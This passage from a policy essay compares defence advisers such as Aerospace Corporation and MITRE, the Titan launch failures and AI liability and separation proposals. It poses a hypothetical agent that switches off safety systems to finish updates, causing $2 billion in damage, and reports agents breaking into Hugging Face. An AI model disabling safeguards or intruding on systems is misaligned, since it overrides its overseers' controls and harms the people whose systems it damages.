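The Pentagon therefore barred Ramo-Wooldridge from building hardware. But in 1958 the firm merged with a manufacturer, Thompson Products, to form the company later called TRW, and kept the advisory work in a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories. Competing manufacturers then had to show their designs to a rival's subsidiary. In 1959 a congressional committee recommended turning the subsidiary into a nonprofit. The next year, the Air Force replaced the subsidiary with a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, as its main space adviser.

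Simon Ramo, one of the firm's founders, told the Los Angeles Times that he had suggested the split and that his company took "a financial beating of millions of dollars" over it. The split also freed the company to make spacecraft. Ramo's company gave up the smaller business to get into the larger one, and its main customer wanted the change. Google had neither reason to let DeepMind go, which may explain why DeepMind's attempt to leave failed while Ramo's split succeeded.

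Aerospace later had to judge the work of TRW, the company it came from. In the early 1970s TRW was building communications satellites for the military and wanted to use a single antenna for sending and receiving. Aerospace's engineers argued that the antenna would interfere with itself. TRW built a working model, found that the engineers were right and eventually changed the design. Engineers in a TRW subsidiary might have raised the same objection, but they would have had to contradict their parent company in front of its customer.

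### How MITRE left a university laboratory

MITRE began with a split between research and operational work. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had developed SAGE, a network of radars and computers for detecting Soviet bombers. According to MITRE's history of SAGE, as the project moved from an experiment to a working military system, people increasingly doubted that a university should run it. On July 21, 1958, the engineering work moved to MITRE, a new nonprofit. Robert Everett became its technical director, and 485 other Lincoln employees joined him. MITRE remained SAGE's lead systems engineer until the system was replaced in the 1980s.

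Hundreds of people who knew the system moved with it, so the split seems to have avoided much of the loss of knowledge that a license between two AI companies could cause. The two organizations also had little reason to fight over money, because the Air Force sponsored both and neither was trying to sell SAGE. Lincoln could return to research without having to find a new sponsor. An AI laboratory that handed its product work to another company would first have to settle who would pay for its research.

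### Rules for an adviser with access to everyone's secrets

Aerospace is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and MITRE runs several. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, these centers get more access than ordinary contractors to staff, facilities, and data from the government and its suppliers, including trade secrets. In return, a center must act in the public interest, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its special access to compete with private companies. According to *High Tech Trailblazers*, a 1984 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's centers did no manufacturing and did not work for the defense industry. Aerospace's contract also barred it from trying to influence legislation.

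These rules depend on each other. A rocket company is more willing to show an adviser its failed tests if the adviser can't use them to win the next contract. An adviser that can't sell products needs another source of steady income, so the regulation encourages long-term relationships with the government, partly to attract good staff. The Air Force can also require access because companies that want to sell it rockets have to accept its terms, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves what evaluators may see.

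The regulation doesn't require separate ownership. A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm may run an FFRDC, as long as the center is autonomous or a clearly separate unit of its parent. An agreement can run for up to five years at a time. Before extending it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, as SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-4*, a commercial guide to the rules, explains. A center therefore has more security than a consultant hired for one project, but it still has to keep its sponsor satisfied.

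### When a builder owns the adviser

The Pentagon also buys a lot of advice from ordinary companies, which are subject to more general rules on organizational conflicts of interest. These rules address the risk that a company will write requirements that favor its own products, judge its own work or an affiliate's, or learn a competitor's secrets while working for the government. A company that directs the engineering of a weapon but isn't responsible for building it generally can't supply that weapon or its major parts. In other cases, officials may accept a plan to keep the advisory staff apart from the rest of the company, and an agency can waive the rules if it considers that in the government's interest.

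By the 2000s some of the largest weapons builders owned large advisory businesses. Northrop Grumman, a maker of aircraft, ships and satellites, owned one called TASC. In May 2009 Congress passed the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, which required the Defense Department to tighten the conflict rules for major weapons programs. With limited exceptions, a company that advised the department on such a program could no longer take a major part in building the weapon, and neither could its affiliates. That November Northrop agreed to sell TASC to the investment firms General Atlantic and KKR for $1.65 billion.

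The law made owning TASC less valuable to Northrop, though it didn't order the sale. Each advisory contract that TASC won could shut Northrop out of a much larger construction contract. If the advice was worth 5% of a program and the construction 50%, Northrop would lose ten times as much revenue as TASC gained. Outside Northrop, TASC could bid for advisory work without putting Northrop's construction contracts at risk.

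TASC remained a for-profit company. Congress had objected to advisers with a stake in what the government built, and a for-profit company can give advice without having such a stake. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from owning the company that evaluates its models, but would still let a commercial evaluator such as Apollo Research sell its services to the developers it tests.

### Three failed Titans

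The Air Force reduced independent checking during the 1990s, so the following years are a rough test of what such checking achieves. Tom Freitag and Bernardo Higuera (2007) describe the earlier system in Crosslink, the Aerospace Corporation's magazine. In the 1980s, teams from Aerospace, the government and contractors reviewed each rocket, reported the risks and disbanded. The teams were large, and their findings often came so late that fixes were expensive. In the mid-1990s the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center dropped most of these reviews to save money, as part of an "acquisition reform" that relied more on contractors to manage their own work. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, kept its reviews.

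Spires (2021), in *Assured Access*, a history of the Air Force's rockets, recounts three failed military launches. On August 12, 1998, an electrical short disrupted the guidance computer of a Titan IV, the Air Force's largest rocket, which pitched over and was lost 40 seconds into flight with a spy satellite on board. On April 9, 1999, badly applied tape kept a connector from separating, and a missile-warning satellite ended up in a useless orbit. Three weeks later, a misplaced decimal point in another Titan's software left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit too. The losses came to nearly $3 billion, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). Two Delta III rockets on commercial flights also failed in those months.

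The Broad Area Review, led by the retired general Larry Welch, counted 12 failures in 200 launches of Atlas, Delta and Titan rockets over 12 years, followed by five in 25 launches over ten months. The failure rate apparently jumped from 6% to 20%. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance of five or more failures in 25 launches. But the review examined those ten months because they had gone badly, so chance is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests.

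A longer series of launches makes the link with the reviews look weaker. *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) lists US launches by year and rocket type. The table adds up its figures for the Titan, Atlas and Delta families, including launches for NASA and commercial customers.

| Years | Independent Air Force reviews | Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | In place | 64 | 5 | 8% |
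| 1994–1997 | Mostly dropped during these years | 79 | 2 | 3% |
| 1998–1999 | Mostly absent | 43 | 5 | 12% |

The rockets failed least often while the Air Force was dropping the reviews. Two of the launches in 1998 and 1999 were also the first flights of the Delta III, and new designs often fail early. Without those two flights, three of the 41 launches in those years failed, or 7%, which is about the same rate as in the early 1990s. Dropping the reviews may have caused failures only later, since a rocket takes years to build and one Titan IV stood on its launchpad for more than two years. But there were too few failures to tell a delayed effect from bad luck.

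### Too many causes at once

The Broad Area Review blamed poor engineering and workmanship, and found that people in government and industry had begun to treat the old rockets as a business about to close. New models were coming, and there was pressure to save money on the remaining launches. The Air Force's in-house support had fallen by nearly 66% in five years, and Lockheed Martin had cut its quality and engineering work on the Titan, which it built. Ellen Pawlikowski, then the NRO's deputy director, adds that nobody had been responsible for a rocket all the way from design to orbit (Pawlikowski, in *Mission Assurance*). She writes that the panel also criticized the checking procedures, which acquisition reform had changed.

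The manufacturers' own inquiries supported parts of this diagnosis. Warwick reported in Flight International that a team commissioned by Lockheed Martin had found an "inappropriate emphasis on cost". Boeing (1999), which built the Delta III, promised more independent reviews and better control of its suppliers.

Vic Whitehead, a Lockheed Martin vice president at the time, disagreed. He blamed "simple errors by experienced people with drastic results" and said a lack of government oversight had nothing to do with them. He had his company's reputation to defend, but he also had a good argument. By his count, 20 to 30 reviews by the Titan team, the government and Aerospace had cleared the first of the failed rockets to fly. That rocket carried a spy satellite for the NRO, which had never given up independent reviews.

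Reduced checking probably did some harm. Someone who tested the flight software with the actual numbers would have had a good chance of finding the misplaced decimal point. But the Air Force lost reviewers, engineers and contractor inspectors at about the same time, on an aging program under pressure to save money, so the record doesn't support the claim that dropping independent reviews caused the failures. It is even weaker evidence about the effects of separation, because Aerospace was independent of the builders before, during and after the failures.

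The cause of the recovery is just as hard to identify. In 2001 the Air Force set up a permanent review team with ten full-time members from Aerospace. The team started examining each rocket a year before launch. It once questioned a rocket motor whose nozzle had fallen off a pallet before workers installed it. Another time it found a nozzle lining made from two tapes, one up to twice as strong or stiff as the other, and the Air Force replaced the motor.

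By Spires' figures, the remaining Atlas II, Delta II and Titan rockets flew 109 times from 2000 to 2018 without a failure. At a 6% failure rate, the chance of 109 straight successes would be about one in 850, so the rockets almost certainly became more reliable. But the Air Force had also added engineers, made one commander responsible for certifying each rocket and followed up on the panel's other recommendations. The reviewers deserve some of the credit, though the most detailed accounts of their successes come from Aerospace and from officials who relied on it.

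### What an independent adviser costs

Stricter oversight added substantially to the cost of the next generation of rockets. Aerospace, the adviser, also faces little competition. It gets much of its work without bidding, which annoyed companies that wanted the contracts. Malcolm Currie, an executive at the satellite builder Hughes Aircraft, told the Los Angeles Times that Aerospace could do its main job with half the staff. He thought ordinary companies could do the work too, but perhaps not "with the same detachment". He had an interest in criticizing Aerospace, which makes his concession about detachment more believable. Conflict-of-interest rules also reduce the number of available builders, because a company that has advised on a program may be unable to bid for it.

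Because Aerospace was independent of builders, it depended on the Air Force, which supplied more than 90% of its revenue in 1985. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force official who often criticized Pentagon spending, called its staff "non-wave makers" and said, "Their money comes from program offices, so they are hopelessly compromised." That is too harsh given the TRW antenna, but challenging a contractor is easier than telling the office that pays you to cancel its own program. Dependence also makes an adviser vulnerable to budget cuts. An article reposted on a blog in 2006 says that Congress cut Aerospace's funding in the early 1990s and forced its first layoffs (*space force misminagement* (2006)).

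An adviser that never builds anything may also lose touch with practical engineering. It has to learn from the builders' work, which is another reason for its privileged access. When the Air Force ordered the Delta IV and Atlas V rockets in the late 1990s, its program office started with only 50 people, but they could log in to both contractors' computer systems and attend any meeting. They worked on the two rockets in separate rooms so that neither company's secrets reached the other. Richard McKinney, who ran the office, said such work required "technically very sharp people". He thought close attention to the design at the start accounted for much of the rockets' later success.

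The government can also lose its own knowledge. By 1983, more than half of the Air Force's Space Division staff were lieutenants, because experienced officers kept leaving for industry. Aerospace supplied the missing institutional memory, but a buyer with little experience can't easily tell when its adviser is wrong. SpaceNews, drawing on a report by Aerospace itself, describes a worse case, in which the Pentagon cut its procurement staff in the late 1990s and gave contractors more freedom. In 2002, the manager of a missile-warning satellite program admitted having had no warning of the contractor's growing technical and cost problems.

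### The customer that can refuse to launch

Aerospace can recommend against a launch, but the government makes the decision. Under the system that Pawlikowski described in 2008, an Air Force commander certified each rocket as fit to fly one or two weeks before launch, after reviews by Aerospace and others. On launch day, a government mission director gave the final "go". A rocket company that disagreed with Aerospace could not launch the satellite on its own authority.

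The Air Force also changed how it paid the builders. It bought each launch at a fixed price and separately reimbursed the cost of the engineers, facilities and data sharing needed for checking. When a single fixed price covers everything, a company that skips a $1 million test keeps the $1 million, and separate reimbursement removes that incentive. This is one answer to the multitask problem, in which a reward for shipping draws effort away from safety. But it is still vulnerable to budget pressure. The National Interest's *Space Force is Forgetting Recent History*, an opinion piece, warns that a proposed cap of $100 million a year on support for each contractor could bring back the cost-cutting of the 1990s.

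The government wants this checking because it loses a lot when a launch fails. If a satellite costs $1 billion, reducing the chance of failure from 6% to 5% is worth $10 million per launch to its owner, before counting lost intelligence or delays. The Air Force pays for the adviser, the rocket and the satellite, so it has a reason to listen when the adviser reports a problem.

Even so, officials who have the power to refuse may not use it well. In January 1986 NASA's managers could have postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, but they waived a temperature limit, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. Officials can also have conflicts of interest. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, gave Boeing inflated contracts and confidential pricing information in return for jobs for herself and two relatives, and went to prison for nine months. Boeing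 also had nearly 25,000 pages of Lockheed Martin's documents. The Air Force suspended three Boeing divisions from new contracts for 20 months, but made exceptions for launches it needed because it didn't want to depend on a single rocket company. Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their launch businesses anyway the year after the suspension ended.

Frontier AI has no customer in the Air Force's position. Governments buy AI models, but a developer that lost a government contract could still sell to millions of other customers. Even a large customer would have less reason to pay for caution, since much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the model. The Pentagon has used its position as a buyer to get fewer restrictions on AI from Google and others, and it punished Anthropic for refusing. An independent adviser hired by such a buyer might report honestly on whether a model worked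 but never be asked whether the model was safe for everyone else.

A rocket also has a countdown, which gives the customer one clear chance to stop the launch. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without any customer's approval. For an adviser like Aerospace to have the same influence over an AI company, someone outside the company would need the right to stop internal deployment and would have to pay for the checks even when they weren't buying anything.

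## Could the law require a split, and who would then be responsible?

No customer of the frontier AI companies has the Air Force's power to insist on separation, so a legislature would have to impose any split that the companies don't want. American law has forced comparable splits on railroads and banks, and several proposals would extend the idea to AI, though mainly out of concern for competition. A split would also open gaps in the safety laws, because some are written as if the company that trains a model also earns the money from it.

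### From railroads to cloud computing

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and applications such as ChatGPT. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. A cloud company that also sells models can charge rival developers more for computing power, or serve them last when chips are scarce. Antitrust suits over such conduct take years, and US courts have made them hard to win, so Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that apply in advance.

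One of their precedents is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, stopped railroads from carrying goods they had a stake in. A railroad that owned a coal mine had an obvious reason to give other mines worse service. The ban was fairly easy to enforce because a regulator only had to show that the railroad owned the mine. Proving unfair treatment would have required evidence about prices and delays.

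Banking is another precedent. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, a history of separation rules, Khan (2019) found that lawmakers had several purposes besides fair competition, including making whole systems more resilient. Banks were separated from other businesses partly out of fear that whoever controlled credit could dominate a region's economy. The think tank ICLE argues that this fear is now much weaker, and notes that large technology firms increasingly do bank-like work without bank charters. An AI split could weaken in a similar way if a product company kept retraining its licensed model until it was practically a developer itself.

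Narechania and Sitaraman would mainly separate cloud computing from the layers above it. Google would have to choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models, but OpenAI and Anthropic could keep both their models and their chatbots.

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further. One of its options would bar model companies from "other markets related to AI", though it doesn't specify which. If coding agents count, Anthropic would have to give up Claude Code, but it could presumably still sell other companies access to its models, so it would still have paying customers and revenue targets. Requiring a research organization to sell nothing would take a stricter law than either proposal describes.

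### Equal treatment instead of a split

*AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University paper by Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), proposes letting developers keep their products but requiring them to treat similar customers alike. Its main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding agent ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to some Claude models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code.

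| Proposal | What the law would forbid | Main harm it targets | What could stay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud from higher layers | A cloud company owning models or applications | Cloud companies favoring their own models | Models and the products built on them |
| Keep model companies out of related markets | A developer running businesses such as coding agents | One company controlling several stages of the supply chain | Training models and selling access to them |
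| Neutrality | Unreasonable differences in price, speed or access | Developers cutting off or slowing rival products | Everything |

Catastrophic risk plays little part in the reasoning for any of these. Narechania and Sitaraman say they focus on market concentration and its harms, and their concern about national security is largely that the supply of chips or computing could fail. Ramzanali and Rajan call innovation in applications the key benefit of neutrality. In a shorter article, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman observes that the debate over AI regulation has been mostly about safety and argues that market structure matters too.

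A neutrality rule could hinder safety. Suppose a laboratory wants to refuse a product company that has too few people watching for misuse. Being understaffed isn't illegal, so the laboratory would have to argue that careless and careful firms aren't "similarly situated", or that its refusal prevents a security incident. When Anthropic gave only about 40 companies access to its Mythos model, an excluded company might have complained under such a law. The sample statute's security exception needs redrafting because, read literally, it excuses developers from protecting against malicious activity, when it was presumably meant to let them do so.

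Other parts of these proposals could help safety. The sample statute would stop developers from using a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer's app. Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises* that several executives have complained that AI companies are getting too much access to such data. A product company with that protection might be more willing to share the records a laboratory needs to trace a fault. Equal-access rules for cloud computing could help even more, because a cloud company that had to serve all developers on the same terms couldn't easily cut off a developer's chips to punish it for refusing a release.

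### Would more competition make AI safer?

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that competition can improve the quality of AI products. In their example, a company with the only cancer-detection software on the market has little reason to make it more accurate. If several were available, a hospital that noticed missed tumors could switch. But the hospital would have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to use in a cyberattack on strangers. Competition mostly improves the kinds of safety that customers notice and value, which don't include protection against catastrophic risk.

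A split between models and products would end the developer's rush to launch its own products, but the developer would still have to win licensees, who can be less loyal than the public. Windsurf, for example, lets its users choose among more than 20 models from competing developers. Business customers also switch developers quickly. According to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40%.

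Suppose a month's delay for safety testing costs a developer 2% of its revenue from its own app and 20% of its revenue from licensees. An integrated company that earns $8 billion from its app and $2 billion from licensing would lose $160 million from the app and $400 million from licensing, or 5.6% of its total revenue. A developer that could only license its models would lose 20%, because the split would have removed its more loyal customers.

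The percentages are invented. The pressure would be lower if no rival had a comparable model. A long exclusive license would also protect the developer, but competition reformers generally want to prevent such deals. If a split also brought in new developers, the pressure to hurry would probably grow.

### Who has which duties now

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it in their work. A company that sells a product under its own name is a provider even if it licensed the model inside it. An electricity company that uses the product is a deployer. California's SB 53 focuses on the developers of frontier models.

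| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Organization that trains the model | Documents it and informs companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also tests them, reduces serious risks, secures them and reports serious incidents | Reports critical safety incidents and publishes basic information at release; a large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework |
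| Company that builds a product on the model | Must manage risks and make human oversight possible if the use is high-risk, such as hiring or running a power grid | Usually no duties, unless it trains a frontier model itself |
| Organization that uses the product | For high-risk systems, follows the instructions, assigns people to oversee the system and reports serious incidents | No duties |
| The developer's internal use | Unsettled | A large developer must manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries of its assessments |
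| Maximum fine | For model providers, 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU's duties on model providers took effect in August 2025, and the Act let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The duties for most high-risk systems were also due to take effect that month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By August, three states had passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to ARI, and Congress was considering several federal bills.

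The EU AI Act's division of duties would still work fairly well after a split. A laboratory that licensed its model for sale in Europe would be the model's provider, and the product company would be the provider of the finished system. But the Act exempts models made and used only for scientific research, as well as most testing done before a model reaches the market. A laboratory that kept its strongest model for its own research might therefore avoid most of the Act's duties.

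A split would cause a bigger problem under California's SB 53, which counts a frontier developer as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Suppose an integrated company with $20 billion in revenue splits into a laboratory that earns $400 million in license fees and a separately owned product company that earns the rest. The two aren't affiliates, so the laboratory would be too small to need a safety framework. The product company wouldn't need one either, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The laboratory would still have to report critical incidents, but it would no longer have to assess the risks of internal use, even though a split does little to reduce them. A well-funded laboratory can have little or no revenue, as Safe Superintelligence does.

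### Regulating the whole company

Setting the threshold by what a developer spends instead of what it earns would close this gap. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as organizations, much as financial regulators do with banks and insurers. The rules might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount.

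They prefer this to the usual trigger, which is the number of calculations used to train a particular model. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Such models also perform better when given more computing power to work on a question, which a count of training calculations does not include. It is also unclear what a regulator should count, for example whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data.

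Regulation of the whole company can also cover dangers that don't depend on any one model, such as theft of research secrets or sabotage by an insider. That makes it well suited to internal deployment. But a split would divide the company whose activities the regulator is supposed to consider together.

Who is covered after the split then depends on which spending the law counts. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion, and the company spent $10 billion a year on research and training and $15 billion on running models for customers. If the law counts only research spending, only the laboratory is covered. If it counts all computing, the product company is covered too.

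Covering only the laboratory would be a mistake if the product company can make the model more dangerous. A licensee might give the model more time to think, connect it to powerful tools or train it further on hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves point out that capabilities and risks increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. ARI's blueprint would cover a developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. It would cover the laboratory regardless of revenue and count internal use as deployment, but a product company that trained nothing would not be a covered developer.

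A law could instead assign duties by function. Whoever trained the model would have to test it and disclose its known weaknesses. Whoever ran it for customers would have to watch for misuse, report accidents to the laboratory, and protect any copy of the model's files they held. Regulators would need more inspectors than they would to supervise one company, and those inspectors would have to check the information passing between the two organizations.

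### A harmful product and a bill for $2 billion

Suppose a laboratory licenses a model to a product company, which builds an agent that updates software for electricity companies. The laboratory has warned the product company that the model sometimes switches off safeguards that block its work. At first, a person must approve each change to a safety system. Customers complain about the delays, so the product company removes this step. A few months later, the agent disables a safety system to finish an update on time, causing $2 billion in damage to equipment.

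All three organizations could have made the accident less likely. The electricity companies could have limited the agent's permissions. The product company could have kept the approval step for $4 million a year. The laboratory could have spent $15 million a year retraining the model.

Suppose the chance of such an accident is 2% a year with neither the approval step nor the retraining, so the expected damage is $40 million a year. Approval alone would lower the chance to 0.2% and save $36 million a year, while retraining alone would lower it to 1% and save $20 million. Once the approval step is in place, retraining would save only about $2 million more, which is less than it costs. The product company was therefore in the best position to prevent the accident.

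But if the product company is worth only $200 million, it can't lose more than that. The approval step then reduces the company's expected loss from $4 million to $0.4 million. That saves $3.6 million, but the step costs $4 million, so the company has no financial reason to keep it.

| Who is liable | Who pays the $2 billion | Who has a financial reason to want the approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the product company | The product company pays $200 million, and victims bear the rest | Neither company |
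| Only the laboratory | The laboratory, if it has the money | The laboratory |
| Both, each for the full amount | The product company pays what it can and the laboratory pays the rest | The laboratory, and the product company if the laboratory insists |
| Whichever was careless | Probably the product company, up to $200 million; the laboratory too if a court finds that it should have done more | Depends on what each expects a court to find |

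The last row is closest to current US law. Victims usually have to prove negligence (a lack of reasonable care) or a product defect. A component's maker can also be liable if the component was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into a dangerous product. A license that assigns all responsibility to the product company wouldn't bind the victims, and Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, expect licensing terms to matter little to a jury. New EU rules for products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and let an injured person claim the full amount from the maker of either the product or a defective component. These rules mainly protect individuals, so they wouldn't cover the electricity companies' equipment.

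In a real case with a similar division, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a mother could sue both Character.ai and Google over her son's suicide, and accepted that Google might be liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. By October, Character.ai had filed for bankruptcy, which shows why victims may also need a claim against the richer company.

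### How liability could push the two sides back together

Some reformers want strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI development to keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, which already carry strict liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply strict liability to catastrophes such as property damage of $1 billion or more. Only the companies that train or control frontier models would have to pay, and deployers would be exempt. In the electricity example, the laboratory would owe the $2 billion, although a court might have to decide whether a licensee that held the model's files also "controlled" it.

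Other proposals would spread responsibility more widely. Several US senators want both the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), so strict liability would probably require new legislation.

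Such legislation could work against a split. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned in October that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The electricity example suggests one reason. A laboratory that has to pay for the accident would give up $4 million in license fees to get the approval step back, but it would then have to check that the product company used it. Building the agent itself would give the laboratory both control over the approval step and the profit from the product. AI companies also have other reasons to expand, and Anthropic already sells products for law firms and design firms, Semafor reports.

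If the law also banned developers from selling products, the laboratory would have to manage its liability through the license. It could run the model on its own servers, require human approval for dangerous actions, inspect the product company and require that company to buy insurance. These are useful safeguards, and strict liability would give the laboratory a strong reason to demand them. The laboratory might also refuse to license its model for anything risky, including uses that would do far more good than harm.

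Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the better general rule, partly because it gives more weight to an activity's benefits to others. He also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He concludes that the government or neutral experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs.

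A separate laboratory would have no product company to help pay for harm that starts inside the laboratory. In one such case, OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). An integrated company can pay for such damage out of its product revenue, but a separate laboratory might have little besides its chips and its next grant. A legislature that required a split would therefore have good reason to make the laboratory carry insurance, as many countries do with the operators of nuclear power plants.
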